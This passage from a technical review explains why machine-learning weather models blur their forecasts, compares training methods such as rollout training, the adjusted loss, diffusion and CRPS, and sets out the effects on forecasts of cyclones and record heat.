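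The second effect, smoothing, appears in several networks. *AICON* (2026) reports that a coarser 52 km version, built before the operational model, was trained on 24-hour rollouts of eight steps. This weakened the fine scales, so multi-step training was dropped altogether. Microsoft's Aurora shows the same smoothing at much longer horizons. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) compares versions of Aurora after different amounts of rollout training, and the version trained on 40 steps has clearly lost energy at short wavelengths by day ten.

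Longer training rollouts also bring diminishing returns. *Technical overview and architecture of the FastNet Machine Learning weather prediction model* (2025) cites an earlier graph network with a one-degree grid that kept improving with rollouts of up to twelve steps, but was only slightly worse with four.

### GraphCast's optimal-blurring test

To measure how much of GraphCast's advantage over HRES came from smoothing, Lam and colleagues added blur to both models' forecasts. They split each forecast into spherical harmonics and multiplied each harmonic by a weight that depended only on its wavenumber. They chose the weights that minimized squared error in 2017 forecasts, separately for each variable, height and lead time, and tested them on 2018 forecasts.

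In the notation of the previous section, the best weight is

$$b_k = C_k\,\sqrt{\frac{P_k(y)}{P_k(x)}}.$$

The filter's weight equals 1 when the amplitude ratio matches the coherence. A weight below 1 means the forecast is still too sharp to minimize squared error, so the filter can be used to test whether a network damps its waves by the right amount.

HRES generally needed more blurring than GraphCast, as expected for a model that doesn't blur its own forecasts. The filter narrowed the gap between their errors but rarely changed which model had the smaller one. GraphCast had the smaller error on 88.0 percent of the 1,380 combinations with the filter, down from 90.3 percent without it.

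The researchers then applied the filter to versions of GraphCast trained on rollouts of different lengths. Versions trained on longer rollouts gained less from extra blurring, and the gains generally began only at lead times beyond the length of the training rollout. Rollout training had apparently taught the network to blur by close to the best amount within that length. At longer lead times, the forecasts kept losing detail but were still too sharp to minimize error.

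Versions with longer rollout training still had lower errors after filtering than versions with little, so a filter did not fully substitute for the longer training. Lam and colleagues conclude that rollout training improves other aspects of skill as well. The comparison can't fully establish this, because their filter blurs the whole globe equally. A network can smooth more where the weather is uncertain and less along a coast or mountain range, and this better-placed smoothing could account for part of the remaining advantage.

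### Lower error and less spread

Brenowitz and colleagues looked at the same trade-off with ensembles. For each model, they averaged nine forecasts with staggered start times, known as a lagged ensemble. At a nominal lead time of five days, the nine forecasts had been running for three to seven days. Some start later than the nominal forecast would, so the method works only for past weather. However, it avoids artificial changes to the starting state, which might suit one model better than another.

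For ensemble members $x_1, \ldots, x_R$ with average $\bar x$ and a true value $y$,

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_m (x_m - y)^2 = (\bar x - y)^2 + \frac{1}{R}\sum_m (x_m - \bar x)^2.$$

The typical squared error of a single ensemble member is the squared error of the ensemble mean plus the variance of the members around that mean. If both terms equal 1, the total is 2. Halving the variance reduces the total to 1.5 and the RMSE by 13 percent, even though the ensemble mean is no more accurate.

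To test the effect of multi-step training, the researchers trained an SFNO network on single six-hour steps for 80 passes through the data. They then lengthened the training rollout to two steps and eventually to eleven, or 66 hours, saving versions of the model along the way. In forecasts of the temperature about 1.5 km up, longer training rollouts substantially reduced the error of single forecasts. The error of the ensemble average and a score for the whole ensemble improved much less. The spread between the forecasts fell sharply, and each longer training rollout reduced it even when the ensemble average was equally accurate.

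That is a serious drawback in an ensemble, whose spread should match the typical error of its average. An ensemble with too little spread makes unlikely weather look less likely than it is. The lagged ensemble of ECMWF's physics-based model came close to matching spread and error, while the SFNO versions moved further from a match with every extension.

The versions with longer rollouts also had more training, about 154 passes for the eleven-step version against 80 for the first. The extra training may explain some of the improvement in accuracy, but it is a less obvious explanation for the shrinking spread. The spread also depended on how much SFNO reduces the resolution of its input internally. Versions that reduced it less had more spread, though they were not significantly more accurate.

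These results help explain why GraphCast and Pangu-Weather performed almost equally well in lagged ensembles. GraphCast's ensemble had less spread than Pangu-Weather's, though their averages were equally accurate, and Pangu-Weather has no multi-step training.

### The average over the trained lead times

*On the effective resolution of AI weather prediction models* (Selz, Allen and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general rule. A perfectly trained model that makes a single forecast approximately follows the mean of the forecast distribution, but only for the lead times included in its loss. An earlier poster, *On the effective resolution of deterministic AI weather models* (Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues), outlines the argument. Waves that the starting state doesn't determine have different positions in different ensemble members, so they cancel in the average.

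The researchers examined the consequences and limits of this rule in ten-day forecasts from Pangu-Weather, Aurora, GraphCast and GenCast, alongside single and ensemble forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based system. They ran each of Pangu-Weather's four networks separately and included two versions of Aurora. The Pangu-Weather networks are a useful test because they share a design and a loss but differ in lead time. Under the rule, one step of the one-hour network should remove only what becomes unpredictable within an hour, while one step of the 24-hour network should remove everything that becomes unpredictable within a day. The rule is less exact for Pangu-Weather than for GraphCast because Pangu-Weather is trained on absolute error, which favours the median. GenCast is a diffusion model, so there is no reason to expect its forecasts to follow the mean.

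For GraphCast, the relevant lead times run from six hours to three days. To follow the mean at all of them, the same network must turn a sharp map into a slightly smooth one, and a slightly smooth map into a smoother one. In principle it can do both, because the missing detail distinguishes a two-day forecast from an ERA5 state. Training doesn't determine what the network should do with maps smoother than those of day three. This fits the optimal-blurring test, in which the forecasts began to need extra smoothing at about day three. Rasp and colleagues also observed that the blurring in learned models is tuned to the time range of their training.

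The rule also affects how to compare models. In an earlier abstract, *On the effective resolution of AI weather models*, Selz, Bruinsma and colleagues (2025) propose rescaling the spectra so that two models are equally smooth before comparing their errors. This method can give a physics-based forecast the same smoothness as the learned model it is compared with, whereas Lam and colleagues gave each model the amount of blur that worked best for it.

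### Four step lengths in Pangu-Weather

In the linear example, the length of the step made no difference because the network was perfect. If training leaves a small error, so that the six-hour network multiplies by 0.89 instead of 0.90, the remaining anomaly is 36 percent too small after 40 steps. If a 24-hour network's factor is also 0.01 too low, the anomaly is only 14 percent too small after ten steps, which cover the same period. Longer steps reduce the accumulated error as long as the error of each step doesn't grow in proportion to its length.

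Pangu-Weather's four networks rely on this. Bi and colleagues always use the combination with the fewest steps, which has an odd side effect. A 72-hour forecast takes three 24-hour steps, but a 71-hour forecast takes eight:

$$71 = 24 + 24 + 6 + 6 + 6 + 3 + 1 + 1.$$

The 71-hour forecast is much less accurate than the 72-hour one for humidity about 5.5 km up and temperature near the ground. The developers note that users could avoid this by starting a 72-hour forecast one hour earlier. The shorter networks are still needed for hourly maps, the most frequent that ERA5 can support, as *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) points out.

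The team avoided rollout training because training on two steps at once takes twice the memory, which would have forced them to use a smaller network. They didn't go beyond 24-hour steps because longer steps were much harder to learn. The 24-hour network is still trained to reduce its error a full day ahead, so it also learns to leave out details that can't be predicted that far ahead.

A newer approach trains one network for several step lengths. *Timestep-Conditioned Transformers for Global Weather Forecasting* (2026) compares such a network with separate ones for each step length, using the same pressure-level height as the earlier examples. The shared network greatly reduced the slow drift of regional averages, but it added some excess energy at wavelengths below about 670 km, which built up over the rollout. The separate networks for 6 and 24 hours stayed very close to ERA5's spectrum.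 The paper suggests that the shared network learned a compromise, with enough damping to steady the short steps but too little for the long ones.

### FuXi's chain of networks

Lam and colleagues found that versions of GraphCast with shorter training rollouts did better early in a forecast and worse later. They suggested combining several versions. FuXi, a model from Fudan University, does this with three networks that all use six-hour steps, one each for days 0 to 5, 5 to 10 and 10 to 15.

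Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *FuXi*, trained a base network to minimize the absolute error of single steps. They then turned it into the short-range network by training it on rollouts that grew from two steps to twelve. The second network started from the short-range network's weights and learned to continue that network's five-day forecasts. Running the short-range network during this training would have taken too much memory, so the team computed six years of its forecasts in advance and stored them on disk. They trained the third network the same way.

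Chaining the networks changes what the later ones learn. The third network learns to predict the real weather of the following days from ten-day forecasts, so its best output is a very smooth map showing a typical state of the atmosphere given the information left in a ten-day forecast. Training in a chain lets the loss cover lead times well beyond ten days without tracing errors back through 60 steps.

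To test the chain, the developers ran the short-range network alone for 15 days. Its anomaly correlation matched the chain's for about a week, then became much worse. They attribute the decline mainly to accumulated error. By the 0.6 rule, the chain's forecasts of 500 hPa height stayed useful for 10.5 days, compared with 9.25 for HRES, and its forecasts of near-surface temperature for 14.5 days, compared with 10.

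Smoothing may have contributed to these gains. Anomaly correlation doesn't change if a forecast weakens all its waves equally, but it rises if the forecast weakens the unpredictable ones most. Take large and small waves with equal energy, and correlations with the truth of 0.9 and 0.2. At realistic strength, the combined correlation is 0.55. If each wave shrinks to its best strength, it becomes

$$\frac{0.9^2 + 0.2^2}{\sqrt{2\,(0.9^2 + 0.2^2)}} = 0.65.$$

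The smoothed forecast passes the 0.6 threshold without any new information.

FuXi's scores also resemble those of an average. A single FuXi forecast did better than the average of ECMWF's ensemble up to day nine and slightly worse after that. When Chen and colleagues built an ensemble by adding noise to FuXi's starting state and randomly switching off parts of the network, its spread grew at first but shrank after day nine. They suggest that the noise died away because it ignored the weather situation. Their test doesn't distinguish this from another possible cause, that the forecasts were all approaching the same average. That would also shrink the spread, just as the difference between any two forecasts in the linear example shrinks by a tenth at every step.

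At the finest scales, repeated steps seem to have added energy to FuXi's forecasts instead of smoothing them. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (2026) found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather had lost fine-scale wind energy by days five and ten, while FuXi had gained too much, possibly because of noise at single grid points. Garg and colleagues had counted FuXi among the models with too little energy at short wavelengths on day five, so the result may depend on the wavelengths examined. *HEAL-ViT* reports spikes in FuXi's spectrum that grow with lead time, and suggests that they come from the edges of the patches into which FuXi divides the map.

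## Training methods that keep fine detail

Longer time steps, longer training rollouts and chains of networks all change how much a forecast blurs, but they don't remove the cause. The loss compares one forecast with one outcome, so the network can lower it by smoothing features whose positions it can't predict. Developers can change the loss so that it no longer rewards smoothing in a single forecast, or they can train a network to make many different forecasts from the same starting state.

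### Separating wave height from wave position

Subich and colleagues kept the single forecast and changed the loss. They began by rearranging the squared error. As before, $x$ is the forecast, $y$ the truth, $P_k$ the energy at wavenumber $k$ and $C_k$ the coherence:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sum_k \left[\left(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\right)^2 + 2\sqrt{P_k(x)\,P_k(y)}\,(1-C_k)\right].$$

The squared difference measures whether the waves have the right height. The rest is a charge for waves in the wrong place, and it contains the forecast's own energy, $P_k(x)$. A network that can't place a wave can therefore lower the charge by flattening the wave. The adjusted squared error closes this loophole by using the larger of the two energies instead:

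$$\mathrm{AMSE} = \sum_k \left[\left(\sqrt{P_k(x)}-\sqrt{P_k(y)}\right)^2 + 2\max\big(P_k(x),P_k(y)\big)(1-C_k)\right].$$

With the adjusted loss, flattening a forecast wave leaves the penalty for low coherence unchanged and adds an error in amplitude. If the real wave has an amplitude of 1 and the forecast wave an amplitude of $s$, the adjusted loss is lowest at $s=1$, however low the coherence. The table compares the two losses for a wave with a coherence of 0.5.

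| Strength of forecast wave | Squared error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.75 | 2.50 |

Training with the adjusted loss produces waves of realistic height but a larger squared error, here 1.00 instead of 0.75. The formula has no constants to tune, but it must treat each wavenumber separately. Otherwise a network could make up for missing fine detail with large-scale waves that are too strong.

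GraphCast's smoothing changes quickly during training, so the researchers could fine-tune the public quarter-degree version instead of training a new model. They trained it on 25,000 batches of single-step forecasts, then on another 7,500 batches while lengthening the rollout to twelve steps. This took 26.2 GPU-days, whereas training a model of this size from scratch usually takes about a GPU-year.

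Subich and colleagues report that fine-tuning GraphCast improved its effective resolution from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures measure different things. At 1,250 km, the unmodified model's day-five forecasts have a quarter less energy than the real atmosphere. The fine-tuned model loses only a little energy at medium scales and recovers it at finer ones, so a limit based on lost energy would depend heavily on the exact cut-off. The researchers instead used the wavelength at which its long forecasts begin to have more energy than the real atmosphere, about 160 km (wavenumber 250). They interpret the excess as noise.

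Rollout training reduced the excess energy and made the longer forecasts more coherent with the truth at every scale. After the single-step stage alone, the excess began at about 450 km. The slight smoothing that remained after the full twelve steps may arise because rollout training requires each map to be a good input for the next step as well as match the truth.

A network could also match the real energy by adding nearly static noise unrelated to the weather. To test for this, the researchers built lagged ensembles of nine forecasts, following Brenowitz and colleagues. The fine-tuned model's forecasts differed more from one another, while the error of their average hardly changed. At longer lead times, the single-step and twelve-step versions had similar spread for most variables, so rollout training with this loss did not seem to make the forecasts converge.

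The ensembles also did better on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS, defined below), which measures the error of a whole ensemble, although rainfall got worse at short lead times. But much of the improvement came from the extra training. For the 500 hPa height at 7.5 days, the adjusted loss reduced the score by 5.7 percent compared with the unmodified GraphCast, and the same training schedule with ordinary squared error reduced it by 4.2 percent. For humidity and wind, a version trained on absolute error scored best, even though its maps were too smooth. The adjusted loss clearly restores the spectrum, but these scores are much weaker evidence that it improves the ensemble.

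### Drawing one possible future

A diffusion model draws one possible outcome at random instead of making a single best guess. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) applied this method to global weather. In training, the network receives a real atmospheric state with random noise added, along with the two states that came before it, and has to recover the original state. The noise ranges from almost none to enough to hide the state completely.

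GenCast starts from pure noise and removes it over many passes through the network, guided by the two latest weather states. The result is one possible state 12 hours later. The model feeds this state back in and starts again with fresh noise. Repeating the whole forecast with different noise gives another member of the ensemble.

Subich and colleagues point out that the loss for removing noise is itself a squared error. The network therefore still learns a conditional mean:

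$$D(z,\sigma) = E\,[X_1 \mid X_1 + \sigma\varepsilon = z,\; X_0,\, X_{-1}].$$

Here $z$ is the noisy map, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\varepsilon$ is random noise of unit size. The average covers only outcomes that fit the noisy map, and fewer outcomes fit as the noise is reduced, so the forecast doesn't blur.

Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass north of a city ($+1$) or south of it ($-1$). The best guess from a noisy value $z$ is $\tanh(z/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Early on, with $\sigma = 3$ and $z = 1.5$, the guess is 0.17, close to the average of the two tracks. The model moves only part of the way towards this guess before making another. Later, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $z = 0.6$, the guess is 0.98, and the storm is almost certainly going north. Other draws of noise send the storm south, but no finished forecast shows a half-strength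 storm on each side.

GenCast makes 15-day forecasts on a quarter-degree grid in eight minutes. Price and colleagues found that it was more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 combinations of variable, height and lead time. The drawback is that diffusion models like GenCast typically need 10 to 100 passes through the network for each forecast step, according to Nordhagen, Haugen and colleagues (2025) in *High-Resolution Probabilistic Data-Driven Weather Modeling with a Stretched Grid*.

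### Scoring two forecasts together

Other ensemble models need only one pass per step, because their developers train them on the CRPS. The score compares a forecast's probabilities with the value $y$ that occurred. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the value will be no higher than $z$, then

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz = E|X-y| - \tfrac{1}{2}E|X-X'|,$$

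where $\mathbf{1}[z \ge y]$ is 1 if $z$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast. A lower score is better. For a forecast with only one possible value, the score is simply the absolute error. On average, it is lowest when the forecast probabilities match the true ones.

Training needs as few as two members, $x_1$ and $x_2$, made from the same starting state with different random numbers. The "fair" version of the score, which corrects for the small size of the ensemble, is then

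$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_1-y| + |x_2-y|\big) - \tfrac{1}{2}|x_1-x_2|.$$

The fair score, where lower is better, rises with each member's distance from the truth and falls with the distance between the two members. In the earlier example, a storm will lower the pressure by 30 hPa at one of three places. The table gives the expected fair score, added up over the three places.

| What the two members show | Expected score |
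|---|---|
| No storm in either member | 30 |
| Dip of 10 hPa at all three places in both | 40 |
| Full storm at the same random place in both | 40 |
| Full storm at a random place, chosen separately for each | 20 |

The forecast with no storm scored best under absolute error, but under the fair CRPS the best of these options is to draw a realistic storm in each of the two members, placed separately. Without the correction for ensemble size, the score subtracts only half as much for the difference between the two members, and the separately placed storms score 30, no better than leaving the storm out.

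The fair score has its own flaw when $x_1$ exactly equals the truth. The terms with $x_2$ then cancel, so $x_2$ can take any value without changing the score. Exact matches are more likely when a computer rounds numbers coarsely to save memory, as it usually does in training. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) therefore used an "almost fair" score, a mixture of 95 percent fair and 5 percent ordinary CRPS.

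A more serious limitation is that the score is calculated separately at each grid point. *FourCastNet 3* notes that an ensemble drawn from the true probabilities would keep its optimal score if someone shuffled the members independently at every point, although the resulting maps would be unphysical. In the storm example, suppose each member has an independent one-in-three chance of a storm at each place. The expected score is still 20, but 30 percent of the members now have no storm, and another 26 percent have two or three.

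### Keeping the map coherent

AIFS-CRPS, the design used for ECMWF's operational AIFS ENS, receives separate random numbers at every point of its internal grid. A small network converts them into adjustments to the signals inside the main network, and training determines how they affect the forecast. The loss does not measure how neighbouring points vary together. Lang and colleagues trained a one-degree version with four ensemble members and a quarter-degree version with two, first on single six-hour steps and then on rollouts of up to three days.

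AIFS-CRPS showed no visible blurring, unlike the AIFS trained on squared error. Its ensemble was also more skilful than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for most variables. An early version gained too much small-scale energy in smooth fields such as pressure-level height, until the developers changed how the model uses its previous state.

FGN, the Google DeepMind model behind WeatherNext 2, also has a loss that scores each point separately, but its randomness is much more restricted. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*, Alet, Price and colleagues (2025) give the network just 32 random numbers per step. Changing any one of them changes all 87 million values in the output. The researchers suggest that under this restriction, the easiest way to score well at every point is to learn how the points vary together.

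FGN's ensemble draws equally on four separately trained networks, to represent uncertainty about the model itself. Its CRPS was better than GenCast's on 99.9 percent of the combinations tested, and 6.5 percent better on average. It was 8.7 percent better for averages over areas between 120 and 3,828 km across, which depend on how neighbouring points vary together. A smaller version with one network and no rollout training still beat GenCast on almost every measure, so the gain doesn't come only from size or longer training.

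Training a model by scoring each grid point separately can produce incoherent maps. Nordhagen and colleagues trained a model with a 2.5 km grid over the Nordic countries, using the same kind of noise as AIFS-CRPS. When the loss included only the CRPS at grid points, the model's fields were spatially incoherent. They then used a Fourier transform to split each regional map into waves and added the CRPS of the waves to the loss, which produced coherent fields. The version without the wave term also had no rollout training at 2.5 km, so the wave term may not explain the whole difference.

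A score computed on waves can detect a shuffled map because each wave depends on every point. FourCastNet 3 applies the same idea to the whole globe. Its loss combines the CRPS at grid points with the CRPS of the spherical harmonic coefficients at all wavelengths, and its noise varies smoothly in space and time. NVIDIA trained it with 16 ensemble members. After 15 days, the energy of a single member stayed within about 20 percent of ERA5's at all wavelengths, averaged over forecasts from 2020.

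NeuralGCM's developers had earlier used scores for waves in training. Their model combines a physics-based solver for large-scale motion with a neural network for clouds and other small processes. For the single-forecast version, one part of the loss measures squared error on smoothed maps, where position is predictable, and another compares only the energy of the short waves, regardless of their position. Subich and colleagues consider it unclear which part of this design reduces the blurring, because the solver should produce fine detail by itself.

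The ensemble version of NeuralGCM is trained with the CRPS on both grid points and waves, but only up to wavenumber 80, or 500 km, because the solver filters out shorter waves to stay stable. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) found that NeuralGCM's winds have too little energy beyond about wavenumber 70. This shortfall begins close to the wavenumbers where the loss stops and the filter acts, so either could be the cause.

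These methods do not always need much compute. *Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) first trained a small model with a 1.5-degree grid on the error of single forecasts, then switched to a two-member CRPS. The model's only randomness comes from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at every step. Training took 2.7 GPU-days in total, compared with 490 days on Google's own AI chips for each of FGN's four networks. The ensemble beat ECMWF's physics-based one on 96 percent of 570 combinations of variable and lead time, although FGN's average score was 6.3 percent better.

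### Fine-scale energy that drifts upwards

Most of these models no longer blur, but some have the opposite fault. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* summarizes a study in which Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and colleagues at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology tested GenCast on a year of forecasts from 2021. They measured the energy of the wind at 300 hPa, near the height of the jet stream. In ECMWF's physics-based forecasts, the smallest scales lose energy as the lead time grows. In GenCast's forecasts, the energy at those scales gradually rose over ten days, and the spectrum levelled off below about 400 km, as it would for random noise.

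To check whether this was noise, the team split the wind into a rotating part, which circles around highs and lows, and a diverging part, which flows out of some areas and into others. The two parts have different strengths at these scales in the real atmosphere, but in GenCast they became equally strong, which is what random noise produces. On maps of how sharply the wind changes from place to place, the physics-based forecasts had crisp edges along the jet stream, while GenCast's map was covered in a pattern like television static.

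Kim suspects that the noise used to generate the forecasts causes this plateau. But the team also found it in AIFS ENS, which isn't a diffusion model, so if noise is the cause, the problem isn't limited to diffusion models.

Chen and colleagues compared four learned ensemble models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 members of each and measuring the wind at 500 hPa. GenCast, AIFS ENS and FourCastNet 3 all had realistic amounts of energy at fine scales. After four and a half days, the physics-based ensemble had lost some fine-scale energy, while GenCast and AIFS ENS had gained some. FourCastNet 3's fine-scale energy had changed little overall, apart from an artificial peak near wavenumber 100. NeuralGCM was the only learned model whose fine-scale energy fell as expected, although it had too little to begin with.

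The two models that gained energy use noise with no connection between neighbouring points, while FourCastNet 3 and NeuralGCM use noise that varies smoothly. That fits Kim's suspicion, but the four models differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only one start date, in June 2021. The comparison also doesn't show where the energy should go. Chen and colleagues interpret the falling energy in the physics-based ensemble as a transfer from small scales to large ones, while the account of Kim's study attributes it to dissipation, the loss of motion to friction. These two explanations can't be distinguished from a change in the spectrum alone.

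FGN and Sonny-ENS have smaller faults of the same kind. At 15 days, some of FGN's humidity maps have a faint honeycomb pattern that matches the network's internal mesh, and its pressure-level heights have a spike in energy at scales near 100 km. Alet and colleagues suspect that 32 random numbers may be slightly too few, so that neighbouring points vary together when they shouldn't. In Sonny-ENS, pressure-level height and near-surface wind have 31 percent too much energy at the smallest scales by day ten.

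### Do the ensembles sample the right distribution?

An ensemble can have good scores at every point and realistic energy at every wavelength, and still give the wrong probabilities for combinations of events. For example, it might give the right chance of flooding in each of two neighbouring cities but the wrong chance of flooding in both. Howard and Barnes (2026) tested for this in *Do AI Forecast Ensembles Sample the Correct Conditional Distribution?*, using a small diffusion model that predicts weekly sea levels at eight tide gauges on the US East Coast, two to twelve weeks ahead.

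The CRPS was calculated for each gauge separately and the variogram score for all eight together. The variogram score compares how much each pair of gauges differs in the forecast with how much it differs in the observations. The reference forecast was drawn at random from past sea levels in the same week of the year. The model beat this reference on the CRPS at every gauge and lead time, but did worse on the variogram score at every lead time. The largest fault was at Atlantic City and the Battery in New York. Sea levels there normally rise and fall almost in unison, and the model appears to make them match even more closely.

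To check whether a shortage of data explained this, Howard and Barnes repeated the test on Lorenz-96, a set of 40 simple equations that imitates chaotic weather around a circle of latitude. They could generate as much training data as they wanted, and used amounts equivalent to between about eight months and 170 years. More data improved the CRPS, but the gap between the two scores remained. For forecasts equivalent to ten days ahead, skill on the variogram score stayed near zero however much data they used.

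They also calculated the ratio between the two kinds of skill at the equivalent of five days ahead. A ratio of 1 means the ensemble is as good at combinations as at single points. The ratio was 0.91 for an ensemble run with the true equations, whose spread was matched to the diffusion model's, and 0.75 for the diffusion model itself. A network that makes single forecasts from slightly altered starting states did worst, at 0.42 to 0.58.

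Howard and Barnes conclude that the gap is a property of learned models, but neither of their systems is a global weather model. FGN's good scores for area averages suggest that a large model can learn much of the joint structure. But those scores only show that FGN is better than GenCast, and area averages are less sensitive to errors in the differences between places. How far the problem extends to the large ensembles will remain unclear until someone applies a test like the variogram score to them.

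### Position and stability

A spectrum doesn't show where features are, and increasing a weak wave's amplitude doesn't correct its position. For example, the fine-tuned GraphCast predicted stronger tropical cyclones but located them no more accurately.

A good spectrum on day ten is also weak evidence of a good one on day 500. If the excess in Sonny-ENS kept growing at the same rate, the energy at its smallest scales would be about 19,000 times too high after a year. The excess could instead level off, as a slight one did in the corrected AIFS-CRPS. Lang and colleagues ran that model for 46 days and found it stable, and FourCastNet 3 kept realistic spectra for 60 days. Both periods are far shorter than the two-year runs of Lehmann and colleagues.

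Even two networks with the same design and loss can differ in stability. While developing FGN, Alet and colleagues found that one of their networks produced some unstable rollouts. They noticed the problem in spectra averaged over a year of forecasts and fixed it by retraining that network from a different random starting point.

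## What smoothing does to forecasts of storms and record heat

Weather services issue warnings for a few dangerous days a year, and those days hardly affect a model's average score. A model with smoothed forecasts can therefore rank near the top and still show a hurricane as an ordinary storm.

### A storm's track and its strength

The winds that carry a tropical cyclone along, called its steering flow, form patterns thousands of kilometres wide. GraphCast keeps most of the energy at those scales even after five days, so it can predict a cyclone's path well. The cyclone itself is much smaller, so training on squared error affects its strength far more than its position, as Subich and colleagues explain.

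A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a storm's dip in pressure has the shape of a bell curve with width $a$, and the possible positions of its centre scatter with a standard deviation of $u$ in each direction. The average of all these possible storms is another bell-shaped dip, and

$$\frac{\text{depth of the average}}{\text{depth of each storm}} = \frac{a^2}{a^2+u^2}.$$

With $u = 100$ km, the real centre lies on average 125 km from the middle of the possible positions. A storm 100 km wide keeps half of its depth in the average, and a storm 50 km wide keeps a fifth. A 1,000 km trough in the steering flow keeps 99 percent. The centre of the averaged storm stays in the middle of the possible positions, which is the best single guess for the track, however shallow the average becomes.

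Subich and colleagues compared two five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian, the most intense Atlantic storm of 2022. The forecasts were for 28 September, one from the public version of GraphCast and one from the version they had fine-tuned with the adjusted loss. Both put the storm within about 125 km of its real position, but the public version made it unrealistically weak.

They then checked all tropical cyclones in forecasts started between 20 June and 19 September 2022 against an international archive of observed storms. The public version made the cyclones too weak, and this error grew with lead time. The fine-tuned version kept them about as strong as in ECMWF's analysis. The two versions had equivalent position errors.

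Cyclones in the analysis itself are weaker than observed ones. The new loss removed the weakness that smoothing had added, but not the weakness already in the training data.

Smoothing affects near-surface temperature less than wind. In a comparison with station measurements, both versions of GraphCast had realistic temperature extremes, but the fine-tuned version had more realistic wind extremes than the other. A heatwave can cover much of a continent, which makes it too large for blurring to remove a few days ahead, but at longer lead times large patterns become unpredictable too.

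### Extreme heat 10 to 15 days ahead

*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (Decancq, Mortier and colleagues, 2026) tested six learned models and three physics-based ones at lead times of 10 to 15 days. It covered six major heat events, including the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, with 392 forecasts from each learned model. It defined extreme heat as a temperature at least two standard deviations above the 1990–2019 average for that place, date and time of day.

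Several learned models matched or beat the physics-based forecasts on average error. FuXi did best over all land areas, with an RMSE 8.0 percent below that of climatology, while ArchesWeather's was 5.3 percent below. Yet at most lead times these two models predicted less than 10 percent of the extreme heat, which was less than a forecast that simply repeated the starting day's temperatures.

The match between FuXi's spectrum and the real one dropped sharply between day 10 and day 11, as smoothing set in and the last of its three networks took over. ArchesWeather has an additional source of smoothing because the version tested averages the output of four separately trained networks.

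AIFS, which kept more realistic variability, correctly predicted 17.7 percent of the extreme heat at day 10 and 11.2 percent at day 15. ECMWF's physics-based model correctly predicted more than any learned model at every lead time. A model can raise this percentage by predicting extreme heat too often. The US physics-based model had the highest percentage, but it predicted about 40 percent more extreme heat than occurred. ECMWF's model did not have this advantage, since it predicted 15 to 20 percent less than occurred.

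Even so, the smoother forecasts contained useful information. At six cities hit by the heat events, the RMSE of AIFS was 41.5 percent below that of climatology, compared with 26.4 percent for ECMWF's physics-based model. AIFS still missed the peaks in Vancouver in 2021 and London in 2022. The researchers chose the test periods because they were hot, and compared the learned models with ERA5 but each physics-based model with its own analysis.

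### Record heat, cold and wind

The largest test of record-breaking weather covers shorter lead times. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 to find the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed for each calendar month in every land grid cell outside Antarctica. Any value beyond these limits in the test years, 2018 and 2020, counted as a record. In 2020 alone, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave can account for many heat records.

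Across all the weather of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather all predicted wind better at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time up to ten days. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. These errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record.

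Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a failure to extrapolate. They suggest that the forecasts have an "implicit cap" near the most extreme value in the training data, whereas physical equations have no such limit. Fischer told Carbon Brief that the result was a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly (Tandon 2026, *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*).

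But smoothing would produce much the same pattern without any cap. Measure the weather as departures from normal, scaled to a variance of 1, and assume that forecast and truth follow bell curves with correlation $r$. Now pick out the cases in which the true departure turned out to be $y$. In those cases,

$$\text{average forecast} = \begin{cases} r^2 y & \text{for the conditional mean,}\\ r\,y & \text{for a single run of realistic strength.}\end{cases}$$

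With $r = 0.9$ and a true departure of $y = 3$, the conditional mean predicts 2.43 on average and the single run predicts 2.70. With $y = 4$, they predict 3.24 and 3.60. Both shortfalls grow in proportion to $y$, and the conditional mean's shortfall is almost twice the single run's.

Neither forecast is biased over all weather. But selecting the hottest outcomes also selects days when the unpredictable part of the weather happened to add heat. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Beyond the record*, that even an ideal forecast of the mean falls further short as the chosen events become more extreme. The effect may also help explain why *Turning Up the Heat* (2025), a study of 60 US heatwaves, found that forecasts 5 to 10 days before the heat began were too cool in a physics-based ensemble, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather.

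This doesn't explain everything Zhang and colleagues found. If two forecasts have the same correlation with the truth, the formula implies that the gap between them widens with lead time until the correlation falls to 0.5, but in the actual comparison the gap was widest at short lead times. Something else must contribute, such as differences in the data used as the truth or real difficulty with unfamiliar weather.

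### Missed records and false alarms

A test that includes only observed records has another weakness, known as the forecaster's dilemma. It doesn't penalize false alarms, so a forecaster could do well by always predicting records. Zhang and colleagues therefore added two checks. When they counted both missed records and false alarms, HRES again did better than the learned models. HRES also had smaller errors than GraphCast when both models had predicted a record.

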